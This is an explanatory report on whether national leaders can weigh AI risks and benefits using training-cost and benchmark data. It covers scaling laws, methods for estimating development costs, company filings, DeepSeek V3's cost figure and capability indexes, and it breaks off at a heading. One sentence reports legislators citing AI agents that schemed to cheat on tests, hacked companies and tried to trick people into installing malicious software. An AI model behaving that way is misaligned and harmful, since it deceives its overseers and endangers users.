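# Can national leaders weigh the risks and rewards of AI from training cost and performance data?

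## The proposal and the decisions it is meant to inform

Artificial intelligence (AI) models like those behind ChatGPT have improved largely because their developers keep spending more on computing power. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 independent experts wrote for policymakers. National leaders have to decide whether to pay for the next, costlier generation, restrict it or leave it to the market, often before anyone has built it. It is hard to judge whether that generation is worth its risks, and figures on cost and performance would help a great deal if they could answer even part of the question.

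Lohn (2023), in *Scaling AI*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, gave a qualified yes. He wrote that decisions about research budgets, and about whether to buy bigger computers for today's methods or look for better methods, can be "at least partly guided by hard numbers". He also offered his figures as a baseline for the larger questions that open the brief, including whether companies should pause and whether governments should do more to keep chips from rival nations.

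Heads of state have since addressed the same questions. In a joint statement in September 2026, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), they wrote that AI could improve lives, advance science and strengthen economies, but that the rapid development of the most advanced models posed serious risks to safety and security.

### How a model is trained and run

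A language model is a huge set of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, and the program that uses them to turn a question into an answer. During training, computers run billions or trillions of examples through the model and adjust the weights whenever its output is wrong. Pre-training, the longest stage, uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. In post-training, developers refine the model with selected examples and rewards for good answers.

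Running a model after it has been trained is called inference. Inference also takes computing power, so a developer pays for training once and for inference with every question. Newer "reasoning" models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which tends to make their answers better but more expensive.

All this computing work is usually called compute. Researchers measure training compute in FLOP, each of which is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. In December 2026, the highest estimate Our World in Data listed for any model was about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released that September. The estimate comes from the research nonprofit Epoch AI. In its records, the training compute of notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010.

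A frontier model is one of the most capable in existence at a given time, so models lose the label as more capable ones are released. Its developer may keep the weights private and sell access to the model, or publish the weights, which makes it an open-weight model. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and the developer cannot withdraw copies that have already been downloaded.

Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Lohn's main example was a set of programming problems, scored by the share of a model's programs that solve the problem. Benchmark scores are easy to collect and chart, but the *International AI Safety Report* warns of an "evaluation gap", meaning that tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be once people have it.

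### Lohn's argument

Lohn started from scaling laws, which are equations that describe how a model's error falls as training compute grows. If a developer trains a series of small models and plots their errors against compute, the points tend to fall near a smooth curve, which the developer can extend to predict the error of a larger model before training it. The curve is typically a power law, L = a × C⁻ᵇ, where L is the error, C is the compute, and a and b are constants fitted to past models.

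However, b tends to be small. In one graph from Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox*, halving a model's test loss (a measure of its prediction error) took a million times more compute. That puts b at about 0.05, so each tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by about 11 percent. Starting from one unit of compute, the first 11 percent cut takes 9 more units and the sixth takes 900,000 more. Lohn found a similar pattern in dollars. He estimated that going from a $10 million model to a $100 million one raised the share of working programs from about 65 to about 75 percent.

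The policy implication is that, if each gain costs more than the last, anyone who expects great value or great danger from the next round of spending should explain how a modest rise in performance will produce it. Lohn asked for "extra scrutiny" of such claims, hopeful and fearful alike.

But Lohn pointed out that a modest rise can matter a lot. Suppose a task takes ten steps, a single mistake ruins it, and mistakes are independent. A model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time completes the task in about 35 percent of attempts (0.9¹⁰). At 99 percent per step, it succeeds in about 90 percent. Lohn's own example was multiplication, where one wrong digit spoils the answer, so the ability seems to appear suddenly even though the underlying skill grew smoothly. He thought that writing original malware or a best-selling novel might be "unlocked" by small improvements in the same way.

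He proposed breaking important tasks into subtasks whose success rates do follow scaling laws, to find the level of performance at which a valuable or dangerous ability would arrive. That level would be one of the most useful numbers the exercise could give a leader, but it is mostly missing. Researchers have not found scaling laws for every ability of interest, and *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose their power to restrain advanced AI, still describes work on modelling AI threats as nascent.

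Another complication is that spending more on training is only one way to get better performance. When Lohn wrote in 2023, people who had found a better way to use GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, held the record on his programming benchmark. Their score beat what his curve predicted for a model costing a trillion dollars. More recently, according to the *International AI Safety Report*, improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute at the time of use. A curve that relates only training compute to performance therefore misses a growing part of both the spending and the gain.

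### Cost, ability and worth

Arguments about AI policy often confuse a model's cost, its abilities, and the value or danger of those abilities. Financial records and chip counts show what a model costs, and tests show what it can do. The value and danger of its abilities depend on who uses the model and how everyone else responds, so testing the model alone cannot determine them.

Reported training costs can be misleading, as a case from 2023 shows. Stanford researchers used a few hundred dollars' worth of ChatGPT's outputs to train the smallest of Meta's LLaMA models, and reported that the result, Alpaca, performed comparably to ChatGPT. (Training one model on the outputs of a stronger one is known as distillation.) Other researchers then disputed this, finding that Alpaca had picked up ChatGPT's style more than its content, though later methods narrowed the gap. The few hundred dollars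 also left out everything OpenAI and Meta had spent on the two models that Alpaca depended on.

The mistake of inferring danger from ability is harder to notice. In one competition, an AI agent identified 77 percent of the vulnerabilities in real software. That score would be alarming if only criminals had the agent, but a company's security team can use the same agent to find and fix the flaws. The *International AI Safety Report*, which cites the result, says it remains uncertain whether attackers or defenders will benefit more.

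### Which figures bear on which decision

In 2023, Lohn listed four decisions: whether to pause development, whether to restrict chip sales further, whether a government should pay to develop the most powerful models itself, and whether it should provide computing hardware to its citizens. Legal duties on developers now belong on the list, since several American states have enacted them.

The European Union is now making the hardware decision. It is offering 10 billion euros towards seven "AI gigafactories", data centres with at least 100,000 advanced chips each, and hopes to attract another 20 billion from private investors (McNeil, *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*, 2026). Together that comes to about 4.3 billion euros a site, which leaves little slack, since the European Commission estimates that each site will cost at least 4 to 5 billion (cited in Open Future, *The shaky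 sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories*, 2026). For training frontier models, the most relevant figure is the compute a training run needs, compared with what one site can deliver. A site with 100,000 chips is within the range that developers have been using for pre-training. But if training compute keeps growing 4.3-fold a year, a comparable run two years from now will need about 18 times as much, and a government that wants to stay at the frontier will have to pay again. If the aim is to give hospitals and start-ups somewhere to run existing models, the cost of inference matters more.

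A state that wants its own model must pay for all of its development, including staff and failed experiments, and then for running it. Lohn pointed to BLOOM, an open-weight model from 2022 that reportedly cost $7 million. At today's prices, the useful comparison is with the best open-weight model the state could download for free. That means estimating how many months the free model lags behind the frontier and whether the state's own model would do any better. A small model might be enough. Lohn found in July 2023 that users of Hugging Face, the main repository for public models, downloaded models just below a billion parameters hundreds or thousands of times more often than large ones. People who needed the strongest models were probably using private ones, which his count could not include.

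The relevant figure for export controls is how much ability a rival loses for each unit of compute it cannot get. Diminishing returns can make this loss small. On the curve with b at 0.05, a country with a tenth of the compute has an error only about 12 percent higher, which may or may not include the difference between having a dangerous ability and lacking it. Distillation can narrow the gap further, even when the stronger model's weights are private. But chips also run models, so a shortage limits how many people or military units can use one at the same time, which benchmark scores do not measure.

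A law that imposes duties on AI developers must specify which developers it covers, and it can do so with a training compute threshold set in FLOP. Whether those duties are justified depends more on tests for dangerous abilities and on the record of actual harm, weighed against the cost of complying. The legislators behind the state laws based their case mainly on incidents. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026), they cited reports of AI agents scheming to cheat on tests, hacking companies and trying to trick people into installing malicious software.

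The proposal for a pause has changed most since Lohn wrote. In 2023 it meant a six-month moratorium. By September 2026, more than 70 British MPs and peers were asking Andy Burnham's government to back a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and the government declined (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). About a week later, American lawmakers unveiled a bill for a permanent ban (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). At the United Nations, Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing", and President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. That account comes from Anthony Aguirre (2026, *Statement*), who is a party to the dispute because he runs the Future of Life Institute, which wants a halt to the most dangerous capabilities. In July, employees of several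 AI companies had taken a milder position, asking Washington to support tools for pacing development but not asking any company to slow down yet (Fortune, 2026).

Cost data can help in planning a pause by showing roughly how many developers could afford the next training run, and therefore how many a pause would have to bind. The lag between leading developers and the rest suggests how soon others would reach the same point. But the case for or against pausing rests mostly on the probability of a catastrophe and the value of the benefits forgone, and neither figure measures these. The *International AI Safety Report* uses the term "evidence dilemma" for the choice policymakers face: if they act early, they may adopt useless or harmful measures, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave their societies exposed.

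### Should governments do the measuring?

Lohn used figures that developers and outside researchers had published. Two years earlier, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) had argued in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* that governments should build their own capacity to collect such data, much as they already use figures on inflation and road traffic. Jess Whittlestone was then at the University of Cambridge and Jack Clark at the AI developer Anthropic. They distinguished measurement, or gathering information that reduces uncertainty about something, from monitoring, or repeating the measurement to show changes.

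Several of their suggestions anticipate Lohn's. Governments could read research papers to work out how much compute a given ability required, and roughly estimate spending on large training runs. If the cost of certain projects rose by a factor of 10 to 100, a government should make sure it could still fund some researchers to experiment at that scale. It could also compare its position with other countries' and watch where large amounts of compute were in use, for early warning of who was likely to build highly capable systems.

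Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to be responsible for the core of this work, though outside researchers could do much of it. Otherwise, they predicted, companies would fund measurement schemes that suited their commercial interests, and officials would keep being surprised and legislate in a hurry. They also recognized that the plan could fail if a government set up a measurement body that never quite connected with the people making decisions. To avoid this, they recommended starting with small pilot projects, each tied to a policy need that some part of government already had.

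Whittlestone and Clark imagined governments working with what an ordinary customer could find out, apart from confidential exchanges about security threats. That information now leaves large gaps. Epoch AI's database has no training-compute figure for about half of its 1,102 notable models, including many of the newest leading ones. *The Closing Window* goes further and calls for mandatory reporting of capabilities, incidents and hardware stockpiles, along with protection for whistleblowers. Without such reporting, a leader's staff have to estimate from outside the companies what the most important models cost.

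## Counting what a model costs to develop

*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) gives two cost figures for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. The first, $40 million, covers the value the hardware lost during the final training run, plus the electricity. The second, $800 million, is the price of buying the hardware. Neither includes salaries or the experiments before the run. A leader's staff therefore have to find out what a cost figure covers before they compare it with another.

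### What to include

The final training run produces the released model. Before it, a developer trains smaller versions, tries out ideas, generates data and abandons some attempts. Cottier and colleagues had only a few cases for estimating how much this work adds. For BLOOM, an open-weight model from 2022, about 63 percent of the compute went into smaller versions. The Meta team that trained OPT-175B, an imitation of GPT-3, put their total cost at roughly twice that of the largest run. Cottier and colleagues chose a multiplier for the final run of between 1.2 and 4, with a median of 2.2. Counting all of development raises GPT-4's hardware cost from $40 million to $90 million.

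People who discuss compute thresholds usually count only the final training run, which makes sense if the law regulates a particular model. The wider count suits a state that plans to develop its own model.

The next choice is how to charge for hardware that will still be useful when the run ends. Cottier and colleagues spread the purchase price over the hardware's life (accountants call this amortisation). They assumed that a chip loses value as better ones come out, so that after a year it is worth about 72 percent of what it cost. Their formula is

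amortised cost ≈ value per chip at the start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32

where 8,760 is the number of hours in a year and 0.32 is the yearly rate of loss. If a developer runs a new $1 billion cluster for 60 days, the hardware cost of the run is about $53 million.

Charging a model for only part of its cluster's cost makes sense only if the owner has a good use for the cluster afterwards, as a large developer does. A government that buys a cluster for one model and then leaves it idle has spent nearly the whole $1 billion on that model. It also needs a data centre to house the chips, and the $800 million figure for GPT-4 leaves out that cost. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, a typical one-gigawatt data centre, including servers, costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run.

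The alternative is to multiply the chip-hours by what a cloud company charges to rent a chip for an hour. This is simpler and is the natural method for a state that owns no chips. Its cost estimates were about twice as high on average as those from the amortised method. Cottier and colleagues think it overstates what leading developers pay, since most of them own their hardware or have negotiated private deals. Both methods show costs growing at nearly the same rate, so the choice hardly matters for trends.

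Staff costs are the hardest to estimate from outside. Cottier and colleagues counted the contributors named in each model's paper (284 for GPT-4), guessed how much of their time each had spent on it, and multiplied by typical industry pay, with a median of $330,000 a year including shares. By this estimate, research staff made up 29 to 49 percent of the development cost of the four models they examined, or 19 to 33 percent without the shares. Hardware made up 47 to 64 percent, so GPT-4's total was probably between $140 million and $190 million. That total excludes the cost of acquiring training data.

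| What is counted | GPT-4 | Question it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Final run: loss of hardware value, plus energy | $40 million | What would it cost to repeat a known recipe on chips one already has? |
| Hardware for all of development, amortised | $90 million | How much computing does a new model use up, failures included? |
| The same, plus energy and research staff | roughly $140–190 million | What does it cost an established developer to create a model? |
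| Buying the training hardware | $800 million | How much money must a newcomer raise before starting? |

The last choice is whether to count the cost of one model or everything a company spends in a year. Much research contributes to several models, and any way of dividing its cost among them is somewhat arbitrary. A yearly total avoids this problem, and companies already report it to investors. It is useful for questions about sustained competition, such as how large an annual budget a national laboratory would need to keep up with the leading companies. But the total usually includes the cost of serving customers, so it overstates the cost of development unless that part is subtracted.

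### From FLOP to dollars

Where a developer has published neither its costs nor its chip-hours, staff can start from an estimate of training compute. Epoch AI converts compute to dollars with this formula:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak chip speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Peak speed is the number of operations a chip could do each second if nothing held it up. Utilisation is the share of that peak that the training run achieves. It is well below 100 percent because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Multiplying peak speed by utilisation, and then by the 3,600 seconds in an hour, gives the useful work one chip does in an hour. Dividing the total FLOP by this gives the chip-hours, and multiplying those by the hourly rental price per chip gives the cost.

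Nvidia's H800, a version of its H100 chip made for the Chinese market, has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. At 35 percent utilisation, one chip does about 1.25 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour, so training a model with 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 80 million chip-hours. That is 100,000 chips for a little over a month, or 20,000 chips for five and a half months. At $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $160 million.

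People outside the company usually don't know the utilisation or the price of an hour on a chip. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) used ranges of 15 to 35 percent for the utilisation of pre-training and $1.50 to $3 for the hourly price. The example costs about $120 million with the most favourable values and about $560 million with the least favourable. An honest briefing would give this range, because a single figure of $160 million suggests far more precision than the inputs have.

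It is easy to use the wrong peak speed, because chips work faster with less precise numbers. For models trained in an 8-bit format, Denain and Wu used a peak about 50 percent higher. Post-training can cause larger errors. In reinforcement learning, a model generates answers and learns from the ones that score well. Generating answers uses the chips inefficiently, so Denain and Wu assumed much lower utilisation for this stage (5 to 20 percent in their main text, 1 to 10 percent in their appendix). At 10 percent, each FLOP costs three and a half times as much as at 35 percent. As developers put more of their compute into reinforcement learning, calculations that apply the pre-training utilisation to all compute will underestimate the cost.

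Prices also go out of date. At 35 percent utilization and $2 per GPU-hour, the 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP estimated for GPT-6 Astra would cost about $1.5 billion. That is probably too high, because OpenAI presumably used newer chips. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49 percent more performance each year since 2023.

The best way to catch an error in a cost estimate is to make a second estimate by a different method. For GPT-4.5, a later OpenAI model, Epoch AI had better evidence about the training cluster than about the FLOP used in training, so it multiplied the number of chips by the training time and the hourly price per chip. Its ranges were 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, 90 to 165 days, and $1.50 to $3 an hour. The lowest values give a cost of $130 million, and the highest give $1.2 billion. This range is wide, but if an estimate based on FLOP fell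 outside it, one of the inputs would almost certainly be wrong.

Researchers can rarely check such estimates against real bills. Cottier and colleagues found only two models for which they knew both the computing resources and the cost. OPT-175B ran for 793.5 hours on a cluster that cost about $2,500 an hour, or $1.98 million. Their cloud-price method gave $1.5 million and their amortised method $0.7 million. For BLOOM, the same methods gave about $2 million and $0.8 million, and the true cost of the final run seems to have been about $1.2 million. The whole BLOOM project cost around $3 million. Although BLOOM's developers worked unusually openly, Lohn cited a figure of $7 million, nearly six times the apparent cost of the final run.

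Cottier and colleagues consider their amortised estimates accurate to within a factor of three or four for models trained on chips like Nvidia's. For Google's models the factor is five, because Google designs its own chips and does not sell them, which makes its costs harder to estimate. GPT-4's estimated cost of $40 million could easily have been $20 million or $100 million, but it is very unlikely to have been $1 billion. That is precise enough for many of the decisions a leader has to make.

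### The research behind the final run

The multiplier of 2.2 came from a few older models, some of them academic or quasi-academic projects. Denain and Wu had better data. In January 2026 two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, listed their shares in Hong Kong, which required them to disclose what they spent on compute for research and development. Both had also published most of their models, so Denain and Wu could estimate the cost of the final runs with the formula above and compare it with the disclosed spending.

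The study matched each company's spending over a year with the models it released over a year beginning one quarter later, because companies spend the money months before a release. It used a range for models whose training compute was uncertain, then repeated the calculation 50,000 times with different plausible values for compute, utilisation and price. For OpenAI, it used an earlier estimate for 2024.

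Final training runs accounted for 9.6 percent of research compute spending at OpenAI, 22.6 percent at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai. The share was low at all three companies, even though OpenAI's research budget was more than twenty times that of either of the others.

For the example run costing $160 million, the highest share implies about $710 million of research compute per final run, and the lowest implies about $1.7 billion. Using the full range of $120 million to $560 million for the final run, research compute could cost from about $530 million to $5.9 billion, excluding staff costs.

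These are rough guides to the size of a research programme, not to the cost of a particular model. The shares describe everything a company did over a period, including work on models that it had not yet released or never would. That may largely explain why they imply multipliers of about 4 to 10, while Cottier and colleagues' range, meant to cover the development of a single model, stopped at 4. The shares also measure money rather than computation, and a dollar of research buys fewer FLOP than a dollar spent on a final run because researchers leave chips idle between experiments and while they track down bugs.

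The individual percentages are uncertain, but none of the corrections described here would make the final run the larger part of the spending. About 40 percent of MiniMax's final-run spending went on one video model, Hailuo 02, which might have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the final-run share at MiniMax falls to about 12 percent, but this is too low because Denain and Wu could not remove the research behind Hailuo from the total. Z.ai's disclosure leaves out research run on hardware it owned. The OpenAI estimate is based on documents OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, when spending for the year's last quarter was still a projection. They listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI took that to mean two years, and so counted $2 billion of research spending in 2024.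 If it meant three, OpenAI's final-run share would be about 8 percent.

A low share suggests that high costs may not keep the number of frontier developers small. If most of the money goes on finding out what works, a competitor who already knows can skip much of it. Followers can learn by reading papers, hiring people or using distillation, so one would expect them to put more of their compute into final runs. MiniMax fits this expectation but Z.ai does not, and Denain and Wu rightly decline to conclude much from three companies.

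### How fast costs have grown

Cottier and colleagues estimated the historical trend from 41 models released between late 2015 and the end of 2023, each among the ten that had used the most compute when it was released. The amortised cost of the final run grew 2.4-fold a year (90 percent confidence interval 2.0 to 2.9). At that pace, starting from GPT-4's $40 million, the most expensive publicly announced run would cost about $1 billion at the start of 2027.

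Growth now looks faster. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that training costs were rising 3.5-fold a year and training compute for leading language models fivefold. (The 4.3-fold growth given earlier covers a wider set of models over a longer period.) Together, the cost and compute estimates imply that the price of a given amount of compute is falling by about 30 percent a year, which is close to what the improvement in chips would suggest.

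Small differences in the growth rate greatly change the projected cost within a few years. If costs had grown 3.5-fold a year since GPT-4, the most expensive run at the start of 2027 would cost about $4.4 billion instead of $1 billion. Anyone projecting the cost of the next generation should show the result at both rates. They should also avoid comparing an amortised figure for one year with a cloud-price figure for a later one, because the change of method alone roughly doubles the cost and would look like most of a year's growth.

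### What company filings add

A company that sells shares to the public must publish its accounts and faces legal penalties if they mislead investors, so its filings are more trustworthy than leaks or executives' remarks. But companies arrange their accounts for investors, who have little need to know what any one model cost.

Epoch AI has broken down spending by MiniMax, Z.ai and Anthropic. It took the figures for MiniMax and Z.ai from their listing documents, and those for Anthropic from press reports of its projections in December 2025, before Anthropic had filed anything.

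| Millions of dollars | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4,500 | 53 | 27 |
| Research and development compute | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
| Inference compute | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| Staff | 2,900 (including other costs) | 48 | 72 |
| Other | (included above) | 86 | 48 |

Staff account for about 25 percent of combined spending on staff and research compute at MiniMax, and about 28 percent at Z.ai. Both shares are slightly below the range Cottier and colleagues found, even though the staff costs may include people who do no research. Staff may be becoming a smaller share of the cost as spending on compute grows, but two companies are weak evidence of a trend.

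Anthropic's figures became public in October 2026, when it applied to list its shares in New York. It spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of the year, up from $2.334 billion in the first half of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). An amended filing in November added the third quarter, when it spent $9.9 billion, more than in the previous six months combined (Dina (2026), *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*). In all of 2023, it had spent $433 million. Josh You (2026) calculated in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that this spending is growing about fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI. OpenAI is still spending more and has committed about $50 billion for 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI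 chip users explorer*.

In the 2025 figures, research and development took about 60 percent of Anthropic's compute spending. The same share of the quarter's $9.9 billion would be about $6 billion. The true figure may well be lower, because Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in the year to that quarter and serving customers has probably taken a growing part of the compute. Anthropic also spent $1.7 billion on personnel, including $1.1 billion in share-based pay. Some employees work in sales or administration, so only part of that amount belongs in the cost of research.

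Higher prices also account for part of the rise in the bill. Anthropic bought $5 billion of the quarter's compute under short-term commitments. It told investors that this compute cost "significantly more" than comparable compute under its multi-year contracts. Using the growth in spending to measure the growth in computing would therefore overestimate how many chips the company had gained.

Other large numbers in the same documents are easy to mistake for development costs. Anthropic's net loss for the first half of 2026 was $80.7 billion, but $72.4 billion of it came from revaluing convertible notes and similar financial instruments. The operating loss was $693 million. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the company also had about $895 billion of purchase commitments and leases, mostly for compute and infrastructure. These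 payments stretch over about two decades, so they belong in a forecast rather than an estimate of what today's models cost. Rijo also notes that the accounts to September are unaudited.

### The $5.6 million model

In December 2024 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a model called V3. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* put the cost of training it at $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million hours on H800 chips at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. DeepSeek stated that this covered only the official training of V3 and excluded earlier research and experiments. The figure was accurate, but treating it as the full cost of developing the model became the best-known mistake about AI costs.

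The number is plausible when checked against the formula. V3 uses about 37 billion of its parameters to process each token (a word or piece of a word), and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training typically takes about six FLOP per parameter per token, which gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. To do that in 2.788 million chip-hours, DeepSeek needed a utilisation of about 33 percent, or about 22 percent against the higher peak for 8-bit numbers, which it used for much of the work. Both values are ordinary. The time is also plausible, since the run would take 57 days on the 2,048 chips DeepSeek said it used.

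In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3 that came close to OpenAI's best on several tests. Many commentators and investors took $5.6 million to be the whole cost of catching up with the frontier, and compared it with the billions American companies were spending each year. On 27 January Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value, as investors wondered whether AI developers would need so many of its chips.

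The comparison set one company's final training run against other companies' entire budgets. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, offered a fairer one that month in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, writing that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from the previous year, had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Amodei runs a competitor and was arguing for tighter controls on chip sales to China, so he had reasons to play down DeepSeek's achievement. Still, if he was right, V3 was several times cheaper to train than a comparable American model, which is impressive but far short of the hundredfold gap in the headlines.

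Later estimates of DeepSeek's wider spending were much higher. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, estimated in *DeepSeek Debates* (2025) that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion, with another $944 million to operate them. The firm believed that DeepSeek shared the servers with High-Flyer, the hedge fund that founded it. Because this hardware served many projects over several years, people who concluded that V3 had "really" cost more than a billion dollars overstated the cost of that one model.

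No one outside DeepSeek knows what V3 cost to develop. If its final run took the same share of research compute as the runs at OpenAI, MiniMax or Z.ai, the compute would have cost between $25 million and $58 million, not including staff. That range is probably a better starting point than either $5.6 million or $1.6 billion for a government wondering whether it could do the same, provided it already has the engineers and can rent the chips.

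## Measuring what a model can do

To find out what its money bought, a developer has to test the model, and most testing starts with a benchmark, which is a set of tasks. The tester runs the model in a harness, which is software that gives it the instructions, lets it use tools such as a code editor, and stops it when it runs out of time or budget. A program or a person grades each result. The score is usually the share of tasks the model completed correctly, and changing any of these steps can change the score.

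### Why single benchmarks stop being informative

Benchmarks are best at telling models apart when the models get a middling share of the tasks right. In tests by CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the cheaper GPT-5.4 mini looked almost equal on problems from a maths competition, scoring 96 and 93 percent. On PortBench, a private set of programming tasks, they scored 78 and 41 percent.

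GPT-6 Astra has even less room to show improvement on some benchmarks. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports 98 percent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard maths problems, and 100 percent on ExploitBench, a hacking test. A far better model could gain only two points on FrontierMath and none on ExploitBench. Mistakes in the benchmark itself also start to matter when scores are this high. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch AI has begun auditing benchmarks, and in one round it verified one, found three flawed and had too little information to judge four others.

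Scores also have a margin of error, because a different set of similar tasks would give a slightly different score. For a score p on n tasks, the 95 percent margin is about 2 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n). GPT-5.5 scored 71 percent on CAISI's 285 hacking challenges, so the margin is about 5 points either way. A score of 90 percent on a 30-question exam has a margin of about 11 points.

A benchmark tends to become less reliable once it is published. Developers train on text from the internet, so the questions and answers can end up in the training data, and the model may then recall answers it could not have worked out. Developers can also train for the kinds of task in a well-known test. Epoch AI sees some evidence that the makers of open-weight models do this more aggressively, which would make their models look closer to the frontier than they are. If a model's score drops when testers switch to new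 questions of the same difficulty, leakage of the original questions into the training data is a likely reason. Private tasks avoid this problem while they stay private, but outsiders cannot check them for mistakes.

A model's score can depend heavily on its harness. On ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent with OpenAI's own harness and 62.7 percent with a neutral one, according to Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Astra Scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The neutral harness is better for comparing models, while OpenAI's gives a better idea of what a well-equipped user could do with Astra, which matters more when estimating its benefits or dangers.

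A bigger token budget can also raise a score by allowing more attempts or longer reasoning within one attempt. If a model solves a problem in 20 percent of attempts and a program can check the answers, ten attempts will produce at least one solution about 89 percent of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰). In its agent tests, CAISI limited models to 500,000 or 1 million tokens, depending on the benchmark. Its scores on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, tend to be lower than other testers' scores, and it thinks this is probably because of differences in token budgets and harnesses.

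### Combining benchmarks into one number

Capability indexes reduce the dependence on any one test by combining many. CAISI and Epoch AI both build theirs on item response theory, a method from educational testing for estimating how able each student is and how hard each question is from the same set of answers. Here the students are AI models. Each model gets one number for ability and each task gets one for difficulty, and the chance of success depends only on the difference:

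chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−(ability − difficulty) ÷ 400))

This S-shaped curve is a logistic function. It is easier to follow using odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. On this scale, also used for chess ratings, every 400 points multiplies the odds by ten. If one model solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1. A model rated 400 points higher has odds of 10 to 1, so it solves the task 10 times out of 11, or about 91 percent of the time.

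| Weaker model's success rate | Model 200 points higher | Model 400 points higher |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 9% |
| 10% | 26% | 53% |
| 50% | 76% | 91% |
| 90% | 97% | 99% |

A 400-point lead raises the success rate by 43 percentage points on a task the weaker model solves 10% of the time, but by only 9 percentage points on a task it nearly always solves. How much a better model helps a country therefore depends on how hard the country's tasks are.

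Nobody knows the abilities and difficulties in advance, so a computer tries different values until it finds those that best fit the observed successes and failures. Testers can then compare two models that took different tests, as long as enough other models took both. The scale's zero point is arbitrary, because adding 100 to every ability and difficulty leaves all predictions unchanged.

CAISI fitted its index to 35 models and 16 benchmarks. A 200-point lead triples the odds of solving a task, so a 400-point lead multiplies them by nine, close to the factor of ten above. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999, each with a 95 percent margin of just under 30 points. The 261-point gap multiplies the odds by a little over four. On a task that Opus 4.6 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed a little over 80 percent of the time. Combining the two margins gives a range of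 about 77 to 84 percent.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies the same idea to whole benchmarks instead of single tasks. Each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope, which is how steeply scores rise as models become more able. Epoch AI estimates these together with the models' abilities, then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from 2025, scores 150. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a score.

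Some of those results come from developers, who may report only favorable ones. To limit this bias, Epoch AI adds results from its own tests and from independent leaderboards. Epoch AI's Anson Ho disclosed that Google DeepMind, whose models are on the index, funded and took part in the research behind the method.

In November 2026 the leading released models were Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November gave Fable 5.2 a record 174 points. According to Epoch AI, the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason. Fable 5.2 scored 24 points higher than GPT-5. At 14 points a year, the expected gain over the 15 months between them was 17 or 18 points.

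Gaps of a few points between rival models mean much less. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* put Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 154.0, with a range from 151.5 to 158.4. Epoch AI has since changed its statistical method to get better-justified ranges (*Our latest work*). It also recalculates the whole index when new results arrive, so a model's score can change even if the model does not. A briefing should take all its scores from the same edition of the index.

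A single overall score also hides differences between skills. GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall and set a record of 170 in maths, but it trailed by 164 to 167 in software engineering (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). Another independent tester, Artificial Analysis, put Fable 5.1 ahead on its two main indexes, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Fable 5.1*. Because independent testers disagree about which model is better, a leader should treat the two as roughly equal and choose by the skill needed.

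### METR's time horizon

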